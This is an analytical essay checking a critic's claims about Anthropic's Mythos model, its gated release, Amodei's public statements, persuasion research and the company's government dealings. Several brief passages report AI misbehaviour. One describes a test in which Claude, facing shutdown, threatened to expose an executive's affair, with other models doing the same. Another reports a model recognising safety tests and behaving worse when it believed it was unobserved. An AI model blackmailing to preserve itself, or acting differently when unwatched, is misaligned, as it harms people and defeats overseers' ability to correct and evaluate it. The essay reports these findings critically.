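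Outside security firms hired by Anthropic examined 6,376 of the possible flaws its models had flagged, only about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. The confirmed flaws include duplicates of known ones and some that maintainers are unlikely to repair.

Maintainers agreed with Claude's severity ratings less than the hired experts had. In September, Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. These were not the 198 reports from April, so the two comparisons don't directly contradict each other. But the September figures give good reason to doubt that April's 89 percent agreement held for the thousands of findings nobody had reviewed.

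Curl had another disappointing experience in the autumn. Its maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner were not security flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Six were minor, and nine were still awaiting assessment.

VulnCheck also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had used only two of them. Garrity took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that the programme was working, since it aimed to repair flaws before attackers could use them.

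Both critics have something to sell or promote. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, as Cornelißen notes, and Cornelißen runs his own small AI-assisted search for flaws. But their arithmetic is easy to check because it rests on Anthropic's published figures. This weakens Malik's charge that the programme was opaque. By November Anthropic had released enough information for its critics to embarrass the company, although Garrity had to work hard to make sense of that information.

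### Whether Anthropic was short of computing capacity

Anthropic may have held the model back because it didn't have enough computer chips to serve such a large model to all its customers. A company in that position would have to ration the model anyway, and would much rather call the rationing a safety measure than admit to a shortage.

If that happened, Malik's idea of controlled revelation would fit very well. Everything Anthropic said about the danger could be true, and the public would still misunderstand why it couldn't use the model.

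The $100 million in credits doesn't settle whether a computing shortage was a reason to withhold the model. At the list price, the credits would pay for 800 billion tokens of output, which is a lot to give away during a shortage. But participants would spread their use over months, and serving the general public would probably take far more computing.

Anthropic's choice of partners fits the safety explanation better than the chip shortage explanation. It picked organisations whose software many people depend on, and the second group had to meet its security requirements before getting access. A company that was only short of chips could have sold access to whoever paid most.

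The releases of 9 June are even better evidence. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so answering a given request should take about the same computing power in either version. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain why Anthropic sold one to the public and kept the other for approved users. A shortage could still have contributed to the two-month wait between April and June. Only Anthropic knows how much capacity it had in April, and it gave only safety reasons on the launch page.

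### What the release of Fable 5 changed

Two days after Malik's essay, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public. Its safeguards use classifiers, automatic filters that look for dangerous content. When a filter flags a request, a weaker Claude model may answer instead. Most customers doing ordinary work therefore get the full model, except when they ask about certain subjects.

Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme for verified professionals, says Anthropic blocks two categories of cybersecurity work. Anthropic always blocks activities with little or no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. It also blocks some work that both attackers and defenders do, but professionals can apply to have those restrictions loosened.

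The release undercut the idea that Anthropic was keeping the model scarce to make it seem important. A company that wanted to preserve the mystery would have had good reason to wait longer than two months. But companies often limit access before a general release to build demand, so the timing doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

Ordinary customers could now judge how well a Mythos-class model wrote code or answered questions, but they still couldn't check the claim that had made Mythos famous. If someone asked Fable 5 to attack a computer, its filters would intervene, so the person would learn little about what the model could do without them. Trusted people still had access that others lacked, but the restriction now applied only to the model's hacking skills instead of the whole model.

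In its announcement of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require very robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop". It released Fable 5 publicly a week later. Perhaps it meant filters that could stop attackers without hindering defenders, since it wrote in the same passage that safeguards had to be both strong and precise. Fable 5's filters could be strong without being precise. But a reader on 2 June would reasonably have concluded that a public release was a long way off, though Anthropic must have been close to one. Malik could have used this as another example of a company choosing which truths to tell and when.

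### Who had access by October

Anthropic kept widening access over the following months, apart from an interruption ordered by the US government. In August it made the cybersecurity abilities of Mythos 5 available to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

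Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that on 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which applies fewer automatic blocks to security professionals that Anthropic has approved. The programme had previously offered a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it now has three tiers, which also cover Mythos 5.1, and applicants need a paid plan or account. The original Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

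In October, security professionals who wanted to test Anthropic's claims could apply for access to the model without working for one of about 200 chosen organisations. This widened what Malik had called a priesthood, but Anthropic still decided who qualified, so critics needed the company's permission to examine the model's most dangerous abilities. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, but six months later it was still running the programme itself.

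## Admitting danger in public

Malik thought that Anthropic's admissions of danger worked as "inoculation against scrutiny", because people stop checking a company that seems to be the only honest one in its industry. Research on persuasion partly supports him, and Anthropic gave up very little by issuing many of its warnings. But Amodei also made predictions that can be proven wrong by a certain date, called for laws requiring AI companies to disclose more, and published findings that make Anthropic's own safety tests less believable.

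### What Amodei said

Malik quotes Amodei three times, and the quotation from a *60 Minutes* interview matters most to his case. In Malik's version, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him to make these decisions. Amodei replied that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making them, and that no one had elected him.

Fortune (2025) gives the exchange in a different order. Amodei first said he was uncomfortable, and added that this was one reason he had "always advocated for responsible and thoughtful regulation of the technology". Cooper then asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" (Altman heads OpenAI), and Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Malik's version joins the two answers, rewords the second and drops the sentence about regulation. He may have copied this version from somebody else.

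The missing sentence matters because Malik complains that Amodei disowned his power "While keeping it." In the full exchange, Amodei also asked the government to limit that power. Critics were skeptical of this too, and Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) adds in its headline that this is conveniently the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. The laws Anthropic has backed in California and New York exempt smaller companies, so they don't crush start-ups, but they mostly require disclosures that Anthropic was already making, so supporting them required little of the company.

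Amodei discussed the concentration of power again in a February 2026 podcast, saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with it and that it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). The first phrase is milder than "deeply uncomfortable". "By accident" is also an odd description of a company that had deliberately raised billions of dollars, and Malik could have made good use of it.

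In Malik's second quotation, from October 2024, Amodei says that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be. Malik took it as proof that Amodei was "the prophet of catastrophe and the prophet of salvation at once". The quotation comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei was explaining why he had written a long essay about AI's benefits when he was known for his warnings. He thought only the risks stood between humanity and a very good future. These views are consistent, just as a surgeon can believe that an operation might cure a patient or kill him.

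A few lines later Amodei complained about AI leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and said it was dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms. Malik quotes the essay but doesn't mention that Amodei rejected the role of prophet in it. Amodei could still be playing that role, since he went on to predict the elimination of most cancer and a human lifespan of 150 years.

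The third quotation is the "rite of passage" sentence from January 2026. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. The phrase "rite of passage" continues that image. Malik says scientists and engineers don't talk like this. He has a point, and it also applies to the ending, where Amodei imagines the same test on thousands of worlds and says the outcome depends on "our spirit and our soul".

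Malik heard the tone correctly, but he picked one sentence out of an essay by Amodei that is mostly argument. Amodei warns against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way" and spends much of the essay on mechanisms, objections and costs. For example, he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 flu. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

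### Which claims could turn out false

Malik calls Amodei's claims of catastrophe and salvation "unfalsifiable". The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Only some of Amodei's claims meet that standard.

| Claim | Made | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filters cost close to 5 percent of the expense of running some models | January 2026 | Yes, at once, but only people who see the accounts can check |
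| Anthropic can train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values it is trained on | January 2026 | By the end of 2026, though nobody has agreed on a measure |
| AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | 2025 | Yes, by 2030, apart from the word "could" |
| If progress continues at its current rate, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years | January 2026 | Yes, around 2030, unless progress slows first |
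| Biology will advance by 50 to 100 years in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | October 2024 | Yes, once people agree that powerful AI has arrived |
| There is a serious risk of a major biological attack over a few years | January 2026 | No, because he gives no probability |
| If one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast | January 2026 | Hardly, because nobody can run history twice |

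Amodei made a similar distinction. When *60 Minutes* suggested that Anthropic's approach was safety theatre, he replied that some things "can be verified now" and that others would depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He added that the company would not always be right.

The prediction about biology is more precise than it looks, because Amodei defined powerful AI by a list of properties. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks on a task, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Unlike most religious prophecies, this definition is specific enough for a critic to check which properties a given model has.

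The word "could" makes the other claims much harder to test. If the threatened half of entry-level jobs survives until 2030, Amodei can say that he only described a possibility. He could solve this by giving probabilities, which other people could score. One common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If the event didn't happen, a forecast of 80 percent would score 0.64 and a forecast of 20 percent would score 0.04. Twenty such scores would show whose judgement to trust, though a single score proves little. Amodei writes that the risk of AI acting against human intentions has "a measurable probability", but he doesn't give a number.

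His general disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the January essay. Near the beginning he says that nothing in it "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Later he sees "a very strong chance" that powerful AI will arrive in the next few years, and would bet "pretty strongly" against the job market adjusting as it did to earlier machines. Those are statements of likelihood, so whether readers find him modest or bold will depend on which passages they remember.

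Amodei's warnings are also hard to judge even in hindsight, through no fault of his. He issues them so that people will take precautions. If no disaster follows, he can credit the precautions, while a sceptic can say there was never any danger. Public health officials face the same difficulty after an epidemic turns out mild, and it doesn't make their warnings dishonest.

The last claim in the table is the best example for Malik's argument. Amodei argues that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable", and that its creation was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor. His reasons include how simple the recipe is and the military value of the result. But Anthropic depends on this claim more than on any prediction of disaster. A careful company does good by joining the race if AI will come anyway, but otherwise it is helping to create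 the danger it warns about. Malik quoted the word "inevitable" only for its tone. He could have added that, just as "manifest" was once an excuse for taking Oregon, "inevitable" is Anthropic's excuse for existing.

### Misleading people with true statements

"Controlled revelation" and "manufactured credibility" do not seem to be established terms in research on deception, but what Malik calls controlled revelation is a familiar subject in that field. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Its opening example is Bill Clinton, who said of Monica Lewinsky in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship". The statement was true because he used the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier.

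In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial use than for housing, and the buyer intended to use it commercially. When the owner asked about this, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others paltered, with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The owners then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, and afterwards learned what the buyer had planned.

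| Buyer's answer | Owners who expected commercial use | Average lowest price | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering worked almost as well as lying. It cut the price by about $7 million, and until the truth came out, the owners trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Then the palterers lost nearly as much trust as the liars, and the gap between them was too small to rule out chance. In both groups, the owners' willingness to negotiate with the same person again fell by about two points on a seven-point scale. In an online version with 155 people, participants also trusted an exposed palterer no more than an exposed liar.

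People who palter don't seem to expect this. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had broken down twice. Of those who could either tell the truth or lie, 55 percent lied. Of those who could either tell the truth or palter, 71 percent paltered, although paltering gave them a smaller chance of a bonus than lying gave the first group. They also rated paltering as far more ethical than lying.

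In a survey in the same paper, 52 percent of 184 executives said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21 percent said they lied in at least some. These figures need more caution than the others. Harvard later found one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, responsible for misconduct in other studies, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data, three of her co-authors say she helped with this survey but with none of the paper's other studies, and the fourth doesn't know.

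If Anthropic misled people in this way, it could expect to gain at first and then lose about as much trust as a liar would. The gain would not be worth the lost trust for a company that has to deal with the same customers, officials and investors for years. But paltering requires a false belief in the audience and a speaker who knows that it is false. In the experiments, the researchers knew what the buyer planned to do with the land, so they could tell which beliefs about it were false. Malik never identifies the false belief that Anthropic planted. He comes closest with the idea that Mythos is important "beyond ordinary measure", but the British government's tests gave that idea some support.

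Rogers and colleagues also found that people judge a palter more harshly when it is given in response to a direct question. Cooper asked Amodei directly who had elected him, and Amodei's answer was plain and true.

### Confessing first

Manufactured credibility resembles a courtroom tactic called stealing thunder, in which a lawyer reveals damaging facts about a client before the other side can. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in 1993 with two mock trials. In the first, 257 students followed a criminal case in which the prosecutor revealed a damaging fact about the defendant, the defence revealed it first, or nobody mentioned it. In the second, 148 students followed a civil case with damaging evidence about a key witness. In both trials, the damaging information did less harm when the side it hurt revealed it first. The researchers' analysis suggested that jurors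 considered that side more credible and that this influenced their verdicts.

This supports Malik quite well. An admission about one matter made people judge the whole case more favourably, and he thinks Anthropic turns talk of risk into trust in its valuation in roughly the same way. Later experiments found a similar effect for companies. In a 2005 study by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, readers found a company more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis.

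But in a 2003 study by Williams, Lara Dolnik and Trevor Case, stealing thunder lost much of its effect when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side was using it to win them over. Malik gave his readers the same kind of warning when he explained how the confession worked. Critics had been saying similar things about Amodei for at least a year, so much of Anthropic's audience had already heard the warning.

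In a 1999 meta-analysis of about a hundred comparisons, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined a related question, whether a message persuades better if it mentions the arguments against it. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection but didn't answer it were less persuasive than one-sided ones. In advertisements, an unanswered objection made the message more credible but no more persuasive. All of these differences were small.

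Anthropic uses both kinds. It told *60 Minutes* about a test in which Claude, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, found out that it was about to be shut down and that the man who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic then said that almost all the popular models it had tested from other companies had also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude no longer did so after Anthropic made some changes. This is an objection followed by a refutation, the form O'Keefe found most effective. Amodei's "No one elected me" is an objection he leaves unanswered, or answers only by asking for regulation. If O'Keefe's averages apply, raising it probably did him little good.

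Malik's word "inoculation" most closely matches a theory that the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. McGuire and his colleagues chose beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Some students read weak attacks on the belief together with rebuttals, and others read only arguments in its favour. When a strong attack followed, the students who had read the weak attacks and rebuttals held on to the belief better. In the same way, people who have heard Amodei raise and answer a mild criticism might resist a harsher one. But inoculation works by giving people counterarguments, and Amodei gives them none when he says that nobody elected him.

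The researchers in these studies recorded verdicts, attitudes and ratings of credibility. They did not measure how much people check a speaker's claims, which is what Malik cares about most. It is plausible that people check less when they trust a speaker, but also that a company attracts more inspectors when it keeps calling its product dangerous.

### Admissions that cost something

If a witness is unavailable, American courts may accept a second-hand report of something he said that was so damaging to his own money or liberty that a reasonable person would have said it only if it were true. By that test, a company's warning that AI might be catastrophically powerful is weak evidence of honesty because, unlike a carmaker admitting that its brakes fail, the company is also telling investors that its product is powerful.

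Malik's theory is that confessing excuses a company's safety claims from outside checks. Some of Anthropic's other admissions fit that theory less well. Amodei wrote in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. He concluded that this made testing before release "much more uncertain". That admission gave readers a reason to distrust the main evidence for Anthropic's safety claims.

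He also listed AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power, after China and other governments, and said that they could brainwash their users. He thought ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be adequate and that AI companies "should be carefully watched". Anthropic had also just disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on governments and companies. Malik describes the admissions that are easy for Anthropic to make as "theoretical risk" and "solemn commitments", but this spying had actually happened, through Anthropic's own product.

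Some of the cost to Anthropic is financial. Amodei says that the filters against biological weapons "cut into our margins", and he names no benefit to the company, saying only that using them is right. Outsiders can't check the 5 percent figure. Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which will cost them money only if they keep the promise.

One of his arguments weakens his case. People had told him that opposing the government on AI policy would bring the company unfavourable treatment. He replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold during the year it had opposed the government. He meant to encourage other companies to speak up, but a stance taken while the company's value was soaring is weak evidence of sacrifice. A month later the administration banned Anthropic from government work in the dispute with the Pentagon, which is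 better evidence that the company would accept a loss.

The dates also count against the idea that Amodei adopted these fears for marketing. He was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 technical paper, when he worked at Google and had no AI company to promote. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's January essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements and work. Amodei notes that Anthropic kept making the same case after talk of AI risk had become politically unpopular.

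Sincerity wouldn't fully answer Malik, though, because sincere people can exaggerate and their beliefs can be profitable. In 2019, when Amodei led research at OpenAI, the company withheld its largest language model, GPT-2, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without disaster. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw the same pattern in 2026. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release, its valuation leapt, and two months later it "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model. Marcus is right about the order of events, but Anthropic had announced that plan in April.

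### Nietzsche and the moral ranking

Malik turns to Nietzsche to explain why a company would want to look responsible. He quotes from the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), where Nietzsche describes a "slave revolt in morality". According to Nietzsche, ancient nobles first called themselves good, meaning strong, healthy and successful, and then called everyone else bad, meaning low or unfortunate. The people they dominated resented them but could not fight back. Nietzsche uses the French word *ressentiment* for the resentment felt by people who can't act on it. They took revenge in their imagination by inventing new values, first calling the nobles evil and then calling themselves good because they were meek, patient and harmless.

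Nietzsche illustrates the trick with lambs and birds of prey. The lambs understandably dislike the large birds that carry them off. But they also call the birds wicked for not restraining themselves and call themselves virtuous for carrying nobody off, presenting their weakness as if they had chosen it.

In Malik's version, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the birds of prey, and Anthropic is the lamb that makes a virtue of caution. He concludes that "the mythos of responsibility is also a competitive weapon."

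There is good evidence that Anthropic promotes a moral ranking of AI companies. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described the years since he left OpenAI as almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things. An experiment with two companies and no control over anything else can't show much, and Amodei was reporting the result as a participant. In the January essay he accused some AI companies of "disturbing negligence" over sexualised images of children and said that the least responsible companies fought hardest against regulation.

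Quartz wrote that the same essay also read as "a positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company worrying aloud. That goes slightly too far, because Amodei credits some other companies with installing filters against biological weapons. He is sensitive about the accusation. In August 2025 he rejected as an "outrageous lie" the view, attributed to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the whole industry (Fortune, 2025).

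Nietzsche's story fits the early Anthropic much better than the company Malik was writing about. The people in the story get only an imaginary revenge because they can't have a real one. In 2021 Anthropic was a small group of people who had lost an argument at OpenAI. By June 2026 investors valued it above OpenAI, and it was selling AI to many of the world's largest businesses. By Nietzsche's standards it had become a bird of prey that still talked like a lamb. Malik could have used that image against the company, but he chose a different one.

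Malik also makes the process sound more deliberate than the passage he quotes requires when he writes, "Anthropic knows this move." Nietzsche does describe priests who fabricate ideals, but he thinks most people who live by slave morality believe in it and deceive themselves before anyone else. On that reading, Amodei could be entirely sincere about safety even if some of his conviction comes from rivalry with OpenAI.

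A discreditable origin also doesn't show that a value is wrong. Nietzsche warned in *The Gay Science* that discovering a morality grew out of an error doesn't settle what the morality is worth. If Anthropic became careful partly to beat Google, its customers would still be better off with a careful company. Using responsibility as a weapon is harmful only if the company wins by seeming responsible while neglecting to act responsibly.

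### Mission statement and capital structure

Malik says nothing solid supports the conduct: "The safety commitments live in the mission statement, not the capital structure." Taken literally, this is wrong. A company's capital structure is the mix of shares and debt it uses to raise money, including the rights attached to each kind of share.

In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The shares let the trustees choose some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority of the board, but don't entitle them to profits. Investors put in billions on these terms. OpenAI had tried something similar with a non-profit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after investors and employees revolted.

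One weakness of the Trust is that the trustees' independence from shareholders depends partly on the shareholders themselves. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but the announcement didn't say how large the majority had to be.

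Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which also gives its mission some legal weight, but less than the name suggests. Its directors must balance profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of safety, but does little to compel them to do so. Only shareholders, not the public the company is meant to benefit, can sue over how directors strike that balance, and they generally need at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less.

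Malik would have had a much stronger case if he had written about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it made that promise conditional, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors carried on. A warning Amodei had given a month earlier turned out to apply to his own company. He had written that commercial competition would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the danger of AI systems acting on their own against people's wishes.

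The new policy may well have been more honest than a promise the company no longer expected to keep. But people had trusted Anthropic partly because of the old policy, and neither the Trust nor the company's legal form prevented the change. Malik was wrong about where all the commitments were, but he was right that Anthropic could revise an important one when it became burdensome.

In October 2026, four months after Malik's death, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. American law makes a company liable to buyers if its prospectus misstates an important fact or omits a fact that readers need in order not to be misled. The rule on omissions is in effect a ban on paltering. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, so they avoid the question of intent that Malik could never settle.

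A prospectus also has to list the main risks to the business, and lawyers make these lists long because a company is harder to sue over a danger it warned investors about. Malik said that normal corporate behaviour "suppresses downside", but companies normally admit risks in a prospectus, and doing so protects them much as he described.

Courts usually treat a general statement, such as a company's commitment to safety, as too vague to sue over. The law therefore holds Anthropic to the revenue and debt figures in its prospectus, the kind of figures Malik had complained about in May, much more firmly than to its claim to be the responsible company.

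## The White House and the Vatican

Malik writes that Amodei "had the Oval Office and the Vatican". Amodei had almost certainly had neither when the essay was published. He went to the White House in April to see two senior officials, and another Anthropic co-founder, Christopher Olah, spoke at the Vatican in May. These mistakes are awkward because Malik's argument depends on who was in the room. He says a chief executive doesn't need to meet the President to discuss policy, so when the two sit down together "the photograph is the output".

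His May column, which mentioned the US government but not the President, had been closer to the truth.

### Whether Amodei had met the President

On Friday 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. According to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model. Officials feared hackers could use such tools to break into the financial system and hoped to strengthen its defences first. The White House called it an "introductory meeting" and said the group had discussed "shared approaches and protocols". Trump said "Who?" when reporters asked him about the visit.

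Malik argues that the White House visit "is not a policy meeting", because policy happens in the agencies. But the head of one agency attended, and his department wanted something specific from the company. The meeting also doesn't seem to have worked well as a photo opportunity, since Axios illustrated its story with an old picture of Wiles and Bessent at the State of the Union address.

Amodei and Trump had met before, at an energy summit in Pennsylvania in July 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Amodei wrote that October that they had had "a good conversation" there about American leadership in AI. Anthropic lists a senator and leaders from the technology and energy industries among the participants.

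The scene Malik describes came closest to happening on 21 May. Trump had planned to sign an order on AI at an Oval Office event with technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the order's text, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The order concerned voluntary cooperation with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the event had gone ahead, Amodei might well have been photographed with the President, though probably alongside his competitors. Perhaps Malik had read about the plan and missed the cancellation.

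Amodei also attended the G7 summit, but that was in mid-June, after the essay had appeared. The clearest evidence comes from September, when Trump invited him to dinner at the White House. *Scoop: Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) called the dinner the first one-on-one meeting between the two men, as did the Washington Post, quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026).

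Curi and Caputo also report that Anthropic had begun talking about a one-on-one meeting with Trump months earlier. Some people had advised against it because, in one senior official's words, "Dario's a little too weird" for the President. This helps Malik's case, since Anthropic apparently wanted the kind of meeting he thought it had already had.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Malik's Amodei is a man whom the state has embraced. The essay never mentions that his company was fighting the government in court.

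The relationship had started well. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement. Claude was also running on classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir. But the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Amodei insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

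The Pentagon and Amodei disagreed about who should set the limits. The Pentagon's wording would let the military do anything the law allowed, including things a future law might allow, while Amodei's would have a supplier forbid some legal uses. Someone who shares Malik's worry about unelected executives might side with the Pentagon here, since Amodei was trying to restrict what an elected government could do with a tool it had bought. But companies are normally free to decide what they sell and on what terms, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier.

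After weeks of negotiation failed, Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic in February 2026 of endangering national security. The government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which shut its products out of Defense Department work, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using them. By the April meeting, that wider order was on hold while the court case continued. On 25 September, a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to the label, so the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems, according to ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026).

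This is hard to reconcile with Malik's claim that Amodei had "collected" the President as a character reference. When the essay appeared, the President's best-known statement about Anthropic was that it endangered the country. Malik's parallel with Augustus also fits poorly, since Anthropic had to sue the government.

In April, Anthropic was courting the government while also fighting it. Axios reports that the two sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from everything else. One official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another, plainly hostile, complained that the company was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and that the tactic was working.

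That complaint is the best support for Malik in the Washington story, because it suggests that Mythos Preview got Anthropic a hearing it wouldn't otherwise have had. But the officials wanted to use the model or feared what it could do, and they would presumably have felt the same if it had been called Opus 5. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles's task was to hear Amodei out and work out which of his claims were nonsense.

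### The orders of June

Malik predicted that contact with the President would make regulation "feel like interference". Two government orders in June 2026, one just before the essay and one just after, are a fair test of this prediction.

Trump signed the first on 2 June, less than two weeks after cancelling the Oval Office event. It set up a framework under which the government can spend up to a month checking a leading AI model for national security risks before the developer releases it. He had rejected the earlier version for fear of losing America's lead over China, and it wasn't immediately clear how much the text had changed.

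The order also lets the government work with "trusted partners" who get early access to new models in order to protect critical infrastructure. Five days before Malik published his essay, the government had thus adopted much the same division between trusted insiders and everyone else as Project Glasswing, the arrangement he called a priesthood. Anthropic's example may have persuaded the government, or people who worry about hacking tools may simply tend to arrive at the same solution.

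Later in June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on the 9th. In the newsletter post *What Dario Wanted*, pastormiles calls the result a shutdown and says that a jailbreak triggered it. A researcher had found a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

If Anthropic had cultivated the White House to keep regulators away, the plan failed within weeks. Amodei doesn't seem to have wanted them kept away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published at about this time, he called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and for the government to have the power to block releases it judged unsafe. pastormiles thinks this should be read first as an act of conscience. It is at least hard to reconcile with Malik's account, in which Amodei wanted to be beyond interference.

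Trump later said little that the company could use in advertising. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Trump rejected the idea in a series of social media posts, one of which named Amodei. Hours before their dinner on 27 September, the President told reporters, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win.'" In *Let's go and let's win*, Constantin (2026) also describes a brief that Amodei's opponents had sent to the White House. In it, they accused him of "a long record of attacking Trump" and treated the Pentagon dispute as proof that he didn't trust the President.

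### Olah at the Vatican

Malik's claims about the Vatican are better supported. On 25 May Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting human beings in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter and one of the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. Leo XIV had signed this one on 15 May, deliberately recalling *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers and capital that Leo XIII signed exactly 135 years earlier. PBS News listed the speakers beforehand as three cardinals, two theologians, the Pope and Olah.

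National Catholic Reporter (2026) calls Leo the first pope to present an encyclical in person and calls Olah's presence historic as well. Its picture from the day shows the two men shaking hands, so Malik's photograph does exist, but with a different founder.

Olah leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models. He opened his speech, which the company published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the need to make money and stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and "pride and ambition". He said good intentions did not remove these pressures, so the world needed people outside the companies to watch closely and say hard things.

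He then put three questions to the Church. How could poor countries share in the gains from AI, when a handful of rich ones were developing it and no mechanism existed for distributing those gains? What would a good life look like for people and families once AI was everywhere? And what kind of thing is an AI model? He said his team kept finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he didn't know what this meant.

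Two weeks later Malik summed up the message of the visit as "We are not reckless. We are humble," which captures the speech's tone well. The speech opens with the kind of admission he had in mind, one that does the speaker little harm and, if the courtroom experiments are a guide, makes the rest easier to believe. *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, an account of the event by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, one of the Vatican offices involved, describes Olah as "speaking candidly". A Church body was thus vouching for a company's honesty, as Malik said the Pope would.

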